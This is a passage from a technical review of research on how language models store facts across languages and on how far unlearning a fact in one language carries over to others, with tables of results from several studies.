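| English source prompt | Target prompt | Answer after the patch | What the copied state contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not yet the object |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin, in its English spelling | The relation and the output language, but not yet the object |
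| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París, in its Spanish spelling | The relation, but not yet the output language |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, answers like the "París" in the last row came from patches in the middle layers. The English "Berlin" in the second row came from later patches, just before the model extracts the object. The last token therefore receives the relation first, then the output language and then the object. Dumas and colleagues found that language came before concept, but they studied translation, where the output language is part of the task itself. (In mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, relation and language arrived at about the same time.)

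Fierro and colleagues interpret the copied state as a function, such as "give the capital, in English", which later layers apply to whatever subject the prompt contains. A function built from an English prompt also works on a subject read in Spanish. They conclude that the model represents subjects and relations largely independently of language, and that extraction depends on the language because information about the language arrives before extraction happens.

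This is good evidence for a shared format but not for a single store. The patch replaces only the last token's state. By then the model has assembled its information about "Alemania", using whichever weights the Spanish text activates. The English function can use the result, but the weights that produced it may differ from those that English text would activate. The comparison also included only facts that the model got right in the languages concerned. EuroLLM answered 2,332 facts correctly in English and 799 in Turkish, so this excluded many facts that it could recall only in English.

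### Facts that get lost near the output

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, studied facts that a model gets right in English but wrong in another language. They assembled 2,619 facts in 17 languages and tested Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M in the languages each model supports. They compared hidden states across languages, both for the same fact and for different facts. In Llama 2, states for facts with different relations began to diverge at about layer 9, and states for facts with the same relation but different objects began to diverge at about layer 12. States for the same fact stayed similar until about layer 28 of 32, where the model switches to the output language.

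On this account the model finds the object and then puts it into a language, whereas Fierro and colleagues found that the language comes before the object. The methods may explain part of the disagreement because, as in the translation experiments, similarity measures and the logit lens can miss a language instruction already present in a state. The two groups also tested different models. In both accounts the last stage depends on language, but they differ on whether the answer ever exists in a language-neutral form.

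When asked in Chinese for Canada's capital, Llama 2 wrongly answers with the Chinese word for Toronto, even though the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in the middle layers. More generally, Wang and colleagues found that the correct answer rises in the rankings through the middle layers even when the model ends up wrong. In those cases, the wrong answer overtakes it near the output.

To try to repair this, they fitted a linear map for each language from a late hidden state to the final one, and used it in place of the layers between. They fitted it on questions that the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2, where the map skipped only the last two layers, and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. So the models had retrieved some of these facts and then failed to express them. But the net gain was only about 15% of the original errors in each model. A better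 map might recover more, and some of the remaining errors may be failures to retrieve the fact at all.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, offer evidence that larger models rely less on the shared space. They gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, then used the logit lens to compare the answer choices in the question's language with their English translations. The 2B and 9B Gemma models favoured the English choices in their middle layers, while the 27B model favoured the question's language from layer 22 onwards. The 27B model's hidden states also clustered by language, while the 9B model's mostly overlapped.

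Lim and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, a model was less accurate in languages where its hidden states were further from English, and those languages shared fewer correct answers with other languages. The link was weaker in the larger models. Pushing hidden states towards English raised accuracy in the smaller models but helped the larger ones much less. Lim and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to encode and retrieve knowledge in each language independently.

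These experiments don't establish that, though it is a reasonable guess. Bayazit and colleagues showed that the logit lens gives a distorted picture of which language a state belongs to. The questions are also a poor test of stored facts. One of the three sets is reading comprehension, where the answer is in the accompanying passage, and another asks for a sensible continuation of a text. A model can process such questions in a language-specific way and still look up facts in a common store.

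### Asking in one language and answering in another

If a model can understand a question but can't express the answer in the same language, letting it answer in another language should help. Xiang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B before any unlearning. They fine-tuned five copies of the model on the TOFU authors, each in a different language, and asked each copy about the authors in the other four languages. Then they asked again, with an instruction to answer in the fine-tuning language. A second model scored each answer out of 100 by judging whether it and the correct answer imply each other.

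The table gives the score when the model answered in the language of the question, followed by the gain from the instruction.

| Language of the facts | Score in that language | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions | Russian questions | Turkish questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | – | 14 (+29) | 11 (+61) | 15 (+30) | 10 (+27) |
| Chinese | 82 | 8 (+11) | – | 9 (+10) | 14 (+12) | 4 (+12) |
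| German | 90 | 16 (+33) | 12 (+22) | – | 16 (+5) | 7 (+18) |
| Russian | 95 | 12 (+20) | 13 (+8) | 5 (+15) | – | 7 (+7) |
| Turkish | 99 | 11 (+33) | 10 (+11) | 5 (+22) | 11 (+17) | – |

The model that had learned the facts in English got almost none of the facts about the authors right when it answered German questions in German. Its score rose by 61 points when the instruction allowed it to answer in English, so it could already retrieve the facts for most of the German questions. This kind of instruction helped for all 20 language pairs, by about 20 points on average.

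But English and German are the most favourable pair. For facts taught in Chinese, no gain exceeded 12 points, although the model scored 82 when the questions were also in Chinese. The results don't show whether the model retrieves few of these facts when asked in other languages or follows the instruction badly. The large gains do show that it can answer a question in one language using a fact it learned in another.

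Skow and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Their benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, in 18 scripts, and 101 of the combinations are low-resource, meaning that they have little training text. The facts come from TOFU and from LUME, another unlearning benchmark, which contains short invented stories and both invented and real biographies. They fine-tuned models from three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3) in 27 languages, with one language per model, which produced 81 models, each with a retain-only model for comparison. Another 22 models learned the facts in several languages at once.

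They varied the languages of the question and the answer separately. With a model taught in Spanish, for instance, they could ask in Hindi and test the Spanish answer, ask in Spanish and test the Hindi answer, or use Hindi for both. Other tests combined each language with English. They also rephrased the questions in 25 ways, such as changing the word order or adding a modal verb, and translated seven of these kinds of rephrasing into 40 languages.

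Instead of letting the model write freely, they fed it the correct answer word by word and recorded the probability that it gave each next token. They then adjusted the result for the answer's length. The gains over the model before fine-tuning were as follows:

| Model family | Question and answer in the taught language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer both in another language |
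|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | +0.85 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3 | +0.84 | +0.47 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3 | +0.76 | +0.45 | +0.03 |
| Average | +0.82 | +0.47 | +0.09 |

Changing the language of the question reduced the gain by a little under half, and changing the language of the answer as well removed most of what remained. When both question and answer were in another language, the models had access to the facts in only 53.5% of those languages, even by a lenient standard (a probability of at least 0.10 and a gain of at least 0.05).

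These figures probably overstate how well questions in other languages retrieve the facts. Fine-tuning in Spanish also teaches a model the style of the Spanish answers, and the method gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer when it scores each later word. Both raise the probability of the later words even if the Hindi question retrieves nothing. These gains are measured against the model before fine-tuning. Measuring them against the retain-only model would remove much of this effect, since that model has learned the style without the facts. The 0.09 also partly measures general fluency, because it averages over many languages in which the models may write poorly on any subject.

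Xiang and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion and is less open to the first objection, because their model wrote its own answers. Models can often read a question in one language and use a fact learned in another, but they are much worse at expressing that fact in a new language. In the toy model, several versions of E lead to the same W, but D often fails.

Neither experiment could have found a fact stored twice. Almost all of these models learned the facts in a single language, so they had no German text from which to form a separate German copy. By contrast, a model may have read a fact about a well-known person in dozens of languages during pretraining, its original training on a large body of text.

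### Facts learned in pretraining

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that fully trained models often fail to carry a fact from one language to another. Knowing how often a model saw each fact in each language helps explain why.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, an English-dominated model with public training data. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that mention both the fact's subject and its object. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. So the model mostly recalls a fact in Russian if the fact appeared in its Russian training data, as one would expect if it had to learn the fact separately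 in each language.

In every language other than English, the model answered more than a hundred questions correctly even though the facts were rare in that language. Liu and colleagues attribute these exceptions mainly to transfer from English. Many involved relations with few possible answers, such as continents and religions, so some may have been lucky guesses.

Hidden states for these rare but correctly recalled facts were closer to their English counterparts than the states for equally rare facts that the model got wrong were. But the states for the facts it got wrong also moved closer to English during training, and the model still didn't learn to recall those facts.

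The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* can separate transfer from direct learning, which correlations like these can't do. On five-choice questions in Persian, its 572-million-parameter model scored 46.6% after training on the full text and 32.4% after training on text without the subjects of the 500 test facts. The original English model, which had not learned Persian, scored 26.0%. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference.

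Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. When the subjects were left out of its Persian text, the model answered 39.9% of the Persian questions correctly if it knew the fact in English and 24.4% if it didn't. For the original English model, these figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. Transfer was close to zero for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text and reached about 50% for the most frequent subjects. Facts about a private individual with few mentions would therefore be among the least likely to transfer.

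Never having seen a person's name in Persian script may make it harder for the model to recognise the name, but this is unlikely to be the whole problem. The researchers partly tested this by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the name but not the facts, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. However, the neutral sentences were repetitive and may have lowered accuracy themselves.

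The strongest case for separate copies comes from Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained bilingual models from scratch and inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in all 16 combinations. They then fitted

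$$\text{acc}_A(f) = \alpha + \beta_A N_A(f) + \beta_B N_B(f)$$

where acc_A(f) is the accuracy on questions about fact f in language A, and N_A(f) and N_B(f) count its appearances in the two languages. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of reading a fact in language B for answering in language A, relative to reading it in A. The straight line is a simplification, since each further appearance actually adds less than the one before.

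The ratio would be 100% if the model kept one copy of a fact for both languages and could use it equally well from either. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. At 0.9%, a fact must appear about 110 times in one language to match one appearance in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9% for English and Arabic.

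Differences in grammar can't be the main reason. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each used its own set of tokens. The ratio was about zero, even at 7 billion parameters. The models learned the same structure twice without matching words between the copies, so here even the concepts weren't shared. When the researchers made matching words share half of their initial vector, the ratio rose to 82.7%.

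In a test on real languages, replacing each Arabic word with the tokens of its English translation, while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised the ratio from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, which paired words with different meanings, the ratio reached only 3.0%.

In another experiment, they added a loss that pulls together the hidden states of translated passages. The ratio reached only 2.5%, though it should have risen sharply if similar states were enough for a model to share facts. Aligning whole passages may still leave individual names and words unaligned, so a finer alignment might work.

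Gaber and colleagues conclude that a model that learns a fact in several languages stores it separately for each one. Their results fit this, but each test question was in the same language as its answer choices. If the model stored the fact once but couldn't express it in Arabic, the ratio would also be low, as in the last column of Skow and colleagues' results. Asking in Arabic with English answer choices would help to tell these explanations apart. The training data also contained no translated documents side by side, and far less text than commercial models are trained on.

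The answer may vary by type of fact, even within one model. In one of the small transformers that Blum and colleagues trained, facts about years carried over perfectly to the other language, but facts about cities did not.

The TOFU authors are therefore an easy case for unlearning in one respect, because a model that learned about them only in English has at most one copy of each fact to remove. The same may be true of a private person whose name appears in a few documents in one language. But a model that has read about a famous author in both English and Russian may store her birthplace twice, as in the toy model with separate stores.

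## When does forgetting in one language carry over to another?

In the toy model, unlearning on English questions carries over to German if it damages the shared store or adds a decline signal that both languages trigger. The earliest experiments found little transfer. In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) made BLOOM unlearn text in English only. Memorisation accuracy, the share of a text's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones, did not drop much in the other languages.

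This is weaker evidence about facts than it seems. In Choi and colleagues' main experiments, the larger BLOOM model predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English sentences chosen for forgetting and 36.6% of those in the test sentences. The model had therefore not specifically memorised the chosen sentences, so unlearning had little to remove except patterns of wording, which are specific to one language.

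Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn*, addressed the question more directly by training models on fake news in one language at a time. The false claims spread to other languages. Unlearning in English alone didn't remove them and could even reinforce them, whereas unlearning in both English and the original language worked. Neither of these early papers determined which languages a given instance of unlearning affects.

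### Two forgotten authors in five languages

Xiang and colleagues measured how forgetting carries over between each pair of languages. They made a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B unlearn TOFU's 1% split (two authors, 40 questions) in one language, then questioned it in all five. They did this with five random choices of authors. The table shows how far the score fell in the model that had learned about the authors in all five languages. Before unlearning, that model scored between 92 and 100 in each language.

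| Language of unlearning | English questions | German questions | Turkish questions | Russian questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 45 | 49 | 19 | 8 |
| German | 39 | 84 | 28 | 21 | 8 |
| Turkish | 32 | 30 | 87 | 11 | 5 |
| Russian | 13 | 13 | 11 | 85 | 7 |
| Chinese | 11 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 90 |

After unlearning in English, someone asking in German would still get about half of the facts, and someone asking in Chinese nearly all of them. When the test language differs from the unlearning language, the margins of error range from 3 to 14 points, so small differences mean little. The losses were specific to the two authors, since scores on the retained authors fell by at most 2 points in any language other than the one used for unlearning.

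The most surprising result comes from a model that had learned the authors only in Turkish and scored 99 in Turkish but 11 in English. Unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, while its Turkish score for the retained authors fell by only 2. Unlearning in German lowered the Turkish score by 29 points, and unlearning in Chinese or Russian lowered it by about 17.

This makes sense if the model could already reach the Turkish facts from English questions, as its 33-point gain from answering those questions in Turkish suggests. The model can learn from the English examples to refuse whenever its internal representation of an author appears. Turkish questions produce much the same representation, so they trigger the refusal too.

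Unlearning carried over more in the model taught all five languages than in the models taught only one. In the five-language model, unlearning in one language lowered the score in another by 20 points, averaged over all 20 pairs of different languages. In the single-language models, unlearning in another language lowered the score in the taught one by 13 points on average. The five-language model could still have stored a separate copy of each fact in each language, though one might expect separate copies to reduce transfer. A refusal that depends on recognising the author would block all five copies at once, and training on parallel translations may itself have drawn the languages together.

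Xiang and colleagues checked the pattern on Gemma2-9B, with only one run per setting. In a Gemma model taught all five languages, unlearning in English spread even more widely. It lowered scores by 76 points in Turkish, 70 in German and 39 in Russian, but only 11 in Chinese. In a few cases, unlearning appeared to make facts easier to retrieve. When Gemma had learned about the authors in English, unlearning in German raised its score on Chinese questions from 12 to 32. A single run with 40 questions can't establish such an effect, but it resembles the reinforcement Lu and Koehn warned about.

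### Script, family and share of training data

The table above allows a rough test of both explanations, because English, German and Turkish use the Latin alphabet, while English, German and Russian are Indo-European. The average drop is 42 points between English and German, which share both script and family. It is 35 for Turkish paired with either of them (script only), about 17 for Russian paired with either (family only), and about 11 for the remaining pairs. A shared script is therefore associated with roughly 25 extra points, and a shared family with 6 or 7.

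The authors' names may explain part of the script effect. A name probably keeps much the same spelling in English, German and Turkish, which would give the model an obvious cue that the questions are about the same person. But only three of the languages use Latin script, so the effect could also come from something else they share.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest that languages with more pretraining data, such as English and Chinese, make stronger sources. Their results fit this only for English. In the five-language Qwen model, unlearning in Chinese lowered scores in the other languages by an average of 14 points, less than unlearning in German (24) or Turkish (20). In Gemma, the average was 5 points for Chinese and 49 for English. A language with a large share of the training data is not a good source if it is otherwise isolated.

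Results from a wider range of languages cast doubt on all of these explanations. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, the TOFU authors in ten languages and then made it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. Their main method, gradient difference, is gradient ascent with a retain term that rewards correct answers. They also trained a retain-only model, so their results can be converted to the measure R, which is 0 at the retain-only level and 1 when there is no forgetting. The table gives R for English paired with each of the other languages.

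| Other language | Latin script | Indo-European | Unlearned in English, asked in the other language | Unlearned in the other language, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | yes | yes | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Indonesian | yes | no | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Korean | no | no | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Russian | no | yes | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Japanese | no | no | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Hebrew | no | no | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Arabic | no | no | 0.65 | 0.66 |
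| Farsi | no | yes | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Hindi | no | yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Forgetting in English carries over strongly to the two Latin-script languages, as the script explanation predicts. Language family is a poor predictor, because Farsi and Hindi are related to English but show the least forgetting. The amount of available text is no better a predictor. On the scale used by Farashah et al., Arabic and Japanese are in the top class with English and Indonesian is two classes lower, but Indonesian shows far more forgetting than either. Farashah et al. conclude that Lu and Koehn's emphasis on resources is not enough to explain the pattern.

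Korean is the anomaly, and none of the usual explanations accounts for it. Forgetting carries over between Korean and English almost as readily as between French and English, even though Korean has its own script, belongs to a different language family and puts its verbs at the end of the sentence.

Farashah and colleagues tested three measures of distance between languages, taken from a database of language properties. Syntactic distance predicted transfer best. Its correlation with the share of probability that survived unlearning was 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method. Distance between sets of speech sounds came next (0.22 to 0.30), followed by other differences in pronunciation (0.12 to 0.17). Results for Korean and Japanese, which have similar sentence structures but different scripts, support this finding. R was 0.27 in Japanese after unlearning in Korean and 0.23 in the other direction.

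Still, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation between language pairs. The study didn't test script distance, so these correlations don't show that syntax matters more than script. It is also hard to see how speech sounds could directly affect a model that only reads text. The syntactic and phonological distances may both partly reflect something else, such as shared vocabulary or how often texts in the two languages appear together.

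### Does internal alignment predict transfer?

These properties all describe languages, but unlearning acts on a model. If a model connects two languages well internally, forgetting should pass between them whatever the languages' history. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 20 language pairs. For each pair, they measured how much a model's score rose when it could answer in the language it had been taught instead of the question language. They also measured how much unlearning in the question language lowered its score in the taught language. The correlation between the two measures was 0.50.

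This correlation gives moderate support, but it depends heavily on individual pairs. The largest gain by far was 61 points, for German questions with English answers, but unlearning in German lowered the English-taught model's score by only 17 points. Without that pair, the correlation would be about 0.66. Comparing the same gains with the drops in the five-language model, which was not used to measure the gains, gives a correlation of about 0.67, so the relationship also holds in a model trained differently.

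Alignment doesn't replace the script explanation, however. The gains average 32 points for pairs among English, German and Turkish and 15 for the others, so the pairs that share a script are largely the same pairs that are more closely aligned. A shared script may help cause alignment, which would agree with Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts carry over much better when matching words in two languages have similar initial vectors. Applying the same test to English and Korean in Aya would be useful, because transfer between them isn't what their scripts would predict.

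### The direction of the asymmetry

Transfer often differs by direction. In Gemma, unlearning in English lowered Turkish scores by 76 points, but unlearning in Turkish lowered English scores by only 14. The distance between the languages can't explain this difference, since it is the same in both directions.

This asymmetry could arise because the shared space leans towards English. A change learned from English questions would then be close to the representations all languages use, while a change learned from Turkish might depend more on features of Turkish. Alternatively, answers in weaker languages may be easier to disrupt.

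But Farashah and colleagues report cases where forgetting carried over more strongly into English than out of it. Unlearning in English reduced the probability of the correct Russian answers to 0.38 of its original value, while unlearning in Russian reduced that of the correct English answers to 0.20. In their French and Indonesian examples, English also loses a fact after unlearning in the other language, but the other language keeps it after unlearning in English.

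Whether forgetting carries over equally in both directions seems to depend on the training loss. The Russian figures come from a version of gradient difference with an added penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Without this penalty, the probability is 0.45 in both directions. Across all nine languages paired with English, plain gradient difference also gives nearly equal averages for R, 0.49 when the unlearning is in English and 0.50 when it is in the other language. With the penalty, these averages are 0.39 and 0.27, so forgetting carries over less from English. An asymmetry found with one method may therefore be weak evidence about the languages themselves.

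The choice of unlearning loss also affects how strongly forgetting transfers. In Farashah and colleagues' experiments, R for French after unlearning in English was 0.67 with NPO instead of 0.16, though NPO also caused less forgetting in English itself, where R was 0.18. They describe the patterns as similar across methods, and the correlations between the methods' results are high (0.77 to 0.92). In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, unlearning in Russian lowered the English score of a model taught in English by 26 points with DPO and by 68 with gradient ascent (judging by the starting scores, the model appears to be Gemma in both cases). They report retain-set results only for DPO, so some of the 68-point drop may be general damage.

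### Why stereotypes spread further than facts

Farashah and colleagues summarise forgetting of facts as mostly confined to one language, which is accurate for NPO but understates how much forgetting transferred with gradient difference. They found much broader transfer when they targeted stereotypes about nationalities. In one of their multiple-choice questions, the model reads that someone is wealthy and must pick the person's nationality from several options, including "Unknown". They trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" over the stereotypical answer, and stereotypical answers became substantially less common in every language they tested.

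This fits the difference between broad and narrow properties in earlier steering experiments. Forgetting an author requires the model to treat that person differently from 198 others, while the model can stop giving stereotyped answers by applying one rule, "choose Unknown", to every question of this type. The rule may be easy to share across languages even if the model represents each stereotype separately, so its success is weak evidence that the stereotypes are gone. The model's initial bias also differed between languages, which makes the drops hard to compare.

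### Facts that survive in another language

A model can still recall individual facts after its average recall has dropped. In Aya, unlearning in English lowered the average probability of the correct French answers most of the way to the retain-only level. But when Farashah and colleagues asked the unlearned model about the awards of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, a TOFU author, it gave a made-up "Pearl of the Persia award" in English and still correctly named the Prix Goncourt in French.

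Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose a score that follows each fact across languages. Take the facts that a model no longer answers correctly in language A, and count how many of them it still answers in language B:

$$ps(A,B)=\frac{\text{number of facts lost in A but still answered in B}}{\text{number of facts lost in A}}$$

The Knowledge Persistence Score for language A is the fraction of facts lost in A that the model still answers in another language, averaged over a set of other languages. Lower is better. If a model has lost 30 facts in English and still answers six of them in German, the fraction for that pair is 0.2. Two languages can both show 75% forgetting but have quite different persistence scores, depending on whether the model lost the same facts in both.

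Unlearning a fact in every language used to teach it can still leave it intact in some of those languages. Hwang and colleagues invented 200 people, with 19 questions about each, and taught Llama 3.1 8B about them in eight languages. They then unlearned some of these people in all eight, keeping Spanish and Afrikaans for testing only. With NPO and a forget set of 1%, a fact lost in one of the eight languages survived in another 15% of the time on average. This rose to 37% with a forget set of 3% and was 31% with 5%.

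The scores for Spanish and Afrikaans were lower, at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. This is probably because the model had never learned the facts in those languages and so had fewer to forget, not because forgetting carried over more thoroughly. The score has no retain-only baseline, so a lucky guess about someone's nationality counts as persistence.

English had the lowest persistence scores of the eight languages, from 0.05 to 0.17. If the model could no longer answer in English, it could rarely answer in any other language. The unlearning covered all eight languages, so these scores don't show that English is the best language to unlearn in. English may be the language in which the model expresses facts most reliably, in which case a fact it can't express in English is unlikely to be available in the others.

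### Forgetting that should stay in one language

So far, more transfer has meant better unlearning, but someone might want a model to withhold information in only one language, for example for legal or cultural reasons. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for both goals. It uses facts about events after July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out, and pairs each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept. For example, it matches facts about Hurricane Helene with facts about Hurricane Milton, another storm of the same season.

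They taught Llama 3.1 8B the facts in ten languages, then unlearned half of them in one language at a time. They scored its answers by word overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The following averages are for the setting in which the model should forget in every language. The other three methods in the study are variants of NPO and gave similar results.

| Model | Facts to forget, language of unlearning | Facts to forget, other languages | Facts to keep, language of unlearning | Facts to keep, other languages |
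|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retain-only model | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues call the transfer incomplete because scores on the forgotten facts stayed higher in other languages than in the language used for unlearning. On average, though, all six methods lowered scores below those of the retain-only model. That model never learned the facts but still scores 0.21 because wrong answers share some words with right ones.

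The last column suggests that much of what looks like transfer here is damage to everything the model had recently learned. With NPO, the score on the facts to be kept fell by about half in the other languages but held up in the language of unlearning, the only one where the retain term protected them. Accuracy on a general reading test in ten languages also fell from 81% to 57%. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, where the forget set was 1% of the facts instead of half, the facts to be kept survived in other languages.

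Results still varied widely between language pairs. With gradient difference, Bengali answers scored 0.009 after unlearning in English, but English answers scored 0.519 after unlearning in Bengali. English was again the stronger source of cross-language forgetting, as in Gemma but not in Aya with the added penalty.

None of the methods confined forgetting to one language. The score for the targeted facts in other languages should have stayed near 0.81, but no method kept it above 0.18. Scores for the facts to be kept also fell sharply in those languages, so this doesn't show that confinement is impossible. When Xiang and colleagues' five-language model unlearned two authors in Russian, it lost 85 points in Russian and only 7 to 13 in the other languages, although nobody tried to confine the effect. Unlearning a small forget set may have little effect on most other languages, whether or not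 the developer wants that.

### Answers in an unexpected language

A low score can also mean that the model has answered correctly in the wrong language. Gradient ascent on English examples lowers the probability of particular English words. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, an earlier paper by some of the researchers who developed the persistence score, points out that a multilingual model can satisfy this objective by switching languages. For instance, if training lowers the probability of "historical fiction", the model can answer "ficción histórica" without forgetting the fact. A score that measures word overlap with the English answer would be 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

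An English-centred model has fewer such alternatives and must move the probability to other English words. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) tests this by comparing Llama 3.1, which had substantial multilingual training, with Llama 2. After English-only unlearning, Llama 3.1 tended to answer English questions in Spanish, while Llama 2 did not mix languages to a comparable extent. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

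How much this affects the results above depends on how answers were scored. Hwang and colleagues translate all answers into English before judging them, and Xiang and colleagues' multilingual judge should also recognise a correct answer in another language. The figures for Aya are more affected because they record the probability of a fixed answer in the expected language. That probability can fall to almost zero while a translation of the answer becomes more likely.

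The word-overlap scores in Shao and colleagues' benchmark have the same weakness, but a second measure uses a multilingual model to compare the meaning of answers, so a correct answer in another language should score well. All six methods scored below the retain-only model on this measure too, so language switching probably doesn't explain most of the loss. A model that switches languages may also have lost the fact. After Aya unlearned Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace in Indonesian, it answered an Indonesian question about it in English and said he was born in Paris instead of Kuwait City.

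## Can a fact stay reachable through another script, wording or answer language?

Two languages differ in vocabulary, grammar, spelling and amount of training text, so any of these could explain why forgetting a fact in one fails to carry over to the other. Smaller changes are easier to interpret. Changing the script or wording of a question mainly tests how a model reads the question, while asking for the answer in another language tests how it writes the answer.

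### Removal by question and answer language

The measure R gives the share of a fact's learned probability that remains on a route after unlearning. Skow and colleagues also report its complement. They call the retain-only model the oracle, so the score's name is oracle-normalized removal:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - R = \frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}} - p_{\text{unlearned}}}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}} - p_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

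Suppose the correct answers have an average probability of 0.90 after fine-tuning and 0.10 in the retain-only model. If unlearning lowers the figure to 0.26, removal is 0.64/0.80, or 80%. If unlearning lowers it to 0.02, removal is 110%.

The retain-only model was never trained on text about the author, but it reaches 0.10 by guessing from the genres novelists usually write in. A score above 100% means a model has fallen below that level because it has either learned to avoid the right answer or become worse at answering in general, not because it has forgotten more thoroughly.

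Skow and colleagues ran unlearning on each of their 81 single-language models in the language of its facts. They used gradient difference, RMU (applied to the eighth layer) and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that needs no frozen reference model. The table gives average removal by route, then two measures of how uneven the forgetting was when both question and answer were in another language.

| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
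|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, question and answer in the taught language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal, only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal, both in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

The figures for the taught language are close to 100% by design, because Skow and colleagues stopped each run at the first checkpoint that had closed at least 95% of the gap to the retain-only model in the language of unlearning. This makes the methods comparable in the other rows, since none can look better just by training for longer.

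Changing only the question's language weakened the forgetting slightly. With SimNPO and RMU, changing the answer's language as well weakened it much more. In the toy model, this would point to damage near the output, but the scoring method may also contribute. It feeds the model the earlier words of the correct answer, and when the answer is in the taught language, those words also appeared during unlearning and may help trigger the forgetting. The averages also leave out the case where only the answer changes language, which would test the output end alone.

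Each percentage is the share of the gap between the fine-tuned and retain-only models that unlearning removed, and the size of that gap varied widely between routes. Removing 91% of a 0.5 gap leaves 0.045 of excess probability, while removing 64% of a 0.1 gap leaves 0.036. RMU's 64% removal in other languages therefore doesn't show that the facts were easier to obtain there than where it removed 91%. Small gaps also make the percentage unstable, because a slight dip below the retain-only level pushes it far above 100%.

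This probably helps explain the 110.5% for gradient difference. The average hides large differences between languages, because overshooting in some cancels out leftover access in others. A typical model still kept about a quarter of its access in its worst language. In 12 of the 70 models Skow and colleagues checked for this, gradient difference left no other language above the retain-only level. RMU left at least one such language in every model. The worst language was Russian in 27 models and English in 10, so the languages where facts survive aren't always those with little training text.

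Languages that gained the most access during fine-tuning generally lost the most during unlearning. When only the question changed language, the rank correlation between gain and loss was 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model family and method. When the answer changed language too, it was 0.35 to 0.90. Some of this correlation is automatic, because gain and loss are both calculated from the fine-tuned probability, but the drop when the answer also changes language again suggests that forgetting is less predictable in that setting.

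### The same Hindi question in two scripts

Hindi speakers normally use the Devanagari script, but many also write Hindi in Latin letters (romanized Hindi). Skow and colleagues made models unlearn facts using romanized questions, then asked the same questions in Devanagari. The answers were in Devanagari throughout.

One question is which genre the TOFU author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

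The two tests use the same language, fact and answer, which excludes several explanations. The model can still write the answer, so unlearning hasn't damaged the stage that puts this genre into Hindi words. The link between Abera and the genre must also survive somewhere in the weights. The answer's words can't have triggered the forgetting on their own, since they were the same for both questions. In the toy model, this leaves two explanations for why the model no longer reaches the fact from the romanized question. Either the stage that reads romanized Hindi is damaged, or there is a suppression signal that only romanized questions trigger.

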